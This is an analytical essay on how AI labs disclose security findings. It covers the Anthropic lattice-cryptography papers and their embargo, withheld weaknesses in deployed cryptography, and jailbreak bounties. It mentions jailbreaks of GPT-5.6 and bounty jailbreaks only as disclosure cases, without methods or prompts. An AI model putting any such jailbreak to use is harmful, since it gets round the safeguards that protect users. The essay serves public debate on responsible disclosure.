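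The attack is a theoretical advance because the computation it needs grows much more slowly with key size than that of earlier attacks. It would therefore be faster than them for enormous keys, but it is far slower for the keys people use. IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky, who helped assess the papers, said that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the weakest versions of the two standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

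Anthropic had given the results to several outside cryptographers on November 16. They and others formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers. The assessment recommends continuing to adopt the new standards at the highest security level that each application can support. The group expects others to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It also found that the other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

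The two-week embargo did not go smoothly. A new website that listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement convinced people that something terrible had happened, according to *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026). Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title without first adding a random value to the title. Somebody had worked out the title by the next morning, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (thezvi). Before the papers came out, three reviewers also described the results anonymously to NPR, which Anthropic helps to fund (NPR, *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

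Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had an advance copy, told the public before the release that Bitcoin and Ethereum were safe from the result. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left such assurances to "random folks like me". Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, thought the paper had not needed an embargo.

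Two weeks seems a reasonable time for outsiders to check whether an attack could be made practical. But Anthropic could have published one sentence about the lattice results, as Kobeissi did, without helping any attacker. It would have been harder to say that all cryptography in use was safe, because by then Anthropic had probably found the other weaknesses that the government announced two days later. Also, if a lab denies every false rumor, its silence about a true one suggests that the rumor is true.

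### Cryptography: what the labs withheld

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. A joint statement with two other US agencies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use but gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

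Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) added on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

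None of these statements names an algorithm, so outsiders have tried to work out which ones are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, looked at which algorithms the NSA wanted replaced and inferred that the attack might work on common elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which can mean much less than the everyday one. Neither account is confirmed, but Valsorda's method shows that defensive advice can reveal a flaw, much as a software patch can.

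The internet company Cloudflare had been briefed. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people not to underestimate the problem and added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Prince then fell back on telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

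Soghoian thinks the secrecy could itself do damage, because organizations that are frightened but poorly informed may rush the transition, spend too much and knock important systems offline. He also criticizes NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards. NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged a faster transition, but Soghoian points out that its statement doesn't seem to address the private discoveries.

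The case for secrecy is stronger for a weakness that AI finds in the main methods of encryption than for most jailbreaks, whose existence surprises nobody. Many mathematicians had tried for decades to break these methods, so news of a weakness could persuade others to try again. The weakness also can't be patched. Everyone has to replace the affected methods, and Britain's timetable for doing so runs to 2035. Replacing them won't protect encrypted messages that spies have already stored in the hope of reading them later, so keeping the attack secret is the only defense left for those messages.

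But secrecy may not last that long. Two companies found weaknesses within a few months of each other, and both warn that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. US agencies have until the end of 2030 or 2031 to move their most important ones, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Naming the affected algorithms soon would help organizations decide what to replace first, and it would reveal less than usual because so many experts are already guessing. The labs could keep the mathematics private for much longer.

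The NSA is also an awkward recipient for such a report, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, but he argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in whether the government keeps such a flaw secret.

### Do labs publish what flatters them?

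Some critics suspect that labs choose what to publish for its effect on their image. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that some people saw Anthropic's caution in releasing Mythos as partly marketing. Knodel thinks the commercial incentives behind AI hype conflict with responsible communication about security. The table compares this suspicion with the simpler explanation that labs withhold what is dangerous.

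| Finding | Effect on the lab's image | Danger of publishing everything | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Embarrassing | Moderate in 2024 | Published the method |
| Lattice attack | Flattering | Low | Published the papers |
| Weaknesses in cryptography in use | Flattering | High | Confirmed they exist, withheld the details |
| Flaws in open-source software | Flattering | High until patched | Published totals, withheld most details |
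| AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Embarrassing | High before the repair | Reported that AISI had found them |
| Jailbreaks from Anthropic's biology bounty | Embarrassing | High for the prompts, low for the fact that one existed | Forbids participants to disclose any of it without consent |

The danger of publishing a finding explains most of these choices fairly well. If Anthropic and OpenAI had cared only about publicity, they would have published a break of widely used cryptography, which would be far more impressive than an attack that no computer can run. Labs have also published some embarrassing findings. For example, Anthropic's dashboard shows how few of its reports have led to patches.

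The critics' explanation fits the biology bounty better, because danger doesn't justify the ban on mentioning jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic also publishes a running count of the flaws Claude finds in other people's software, but its dashboard has no such count for jailbreaks of Claude. Anthropic could add one, and report how long each fix took, without revealing any prompts.

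A lab can also get publicity from a finding it withholds. News that a model has found a secret weakness in the internet's encryption makes the model sound powerful, and only a few people can check how serious the weakness is. Anthropic had sold shares to the public shortly before the November papers came out, so its reputation for such results was worth a lot of money. There is no evidence that this affected the timing of the papers.

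The labs publicly explain their decisions in terms of defense. Anthropic said it published the lattice papers so that others could test them, find their limits and design stronger standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. In May, when Anthropic let its Glasswing partners share what they had found with Mythos, a spokesperson said the partners had asked for the original confidentiality rules. These reasons are plausible, but they don't show what else the labs found and never mentioned.

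CIRG has asked labs to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Without the failures, outsiders can't tell whether a model broke one system out of three or one out of three hundred. Anthropic did report that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, a result that makes its model look less powerful and the cryptography look safer.

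### What labs ask of outsiders

Anthropic's bug bounty requires outsiders to validate every flaw and supply a working demonstration, and it may reject theoretical reports written by AI. Anthropic has sent maintainers thousands of its own AI's findings without an independent check, but only to maintainers who asked for unreviewed findings. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of the company's scanning service and judged only one invalid, though 11 were duplicates.

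Anthropic is much less even-handed about when findings can be published. It publishes its own on schedule even if a maintainer ignores its report, but outsiders who report through HackerOne must wait for its permission to publish. Anthropic also aims to warn every affected project when it finds a widespread flaw, but its biology bounty doesn't clearly let participants do the same.

OpenAI is more consistent, since it usually wants the vendor's consent before a finding is made public, whether it is sending or receiving the report. But it reserves the right to go public if a vendor doesn't respond, and it doesn't give participants in its biology bounty that right.

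Labs accept some of the limits they place on others. Anthropic lets maintainers rate the severity of flaws in their own software, much as it rates jailbreaks of its own models. Both companies consulted the government before saying anything publicly about the cryptographic weaknesses, although an early announcement would have brought them credit.

Anthropic could remove most of the imbalance by applying its own deadlines to the reports it receives. A researcher who found a serious jailbreak could then publish the general part after 30 days, or 44 if Anthropic was close to a fix, and would still keep the prompts private.
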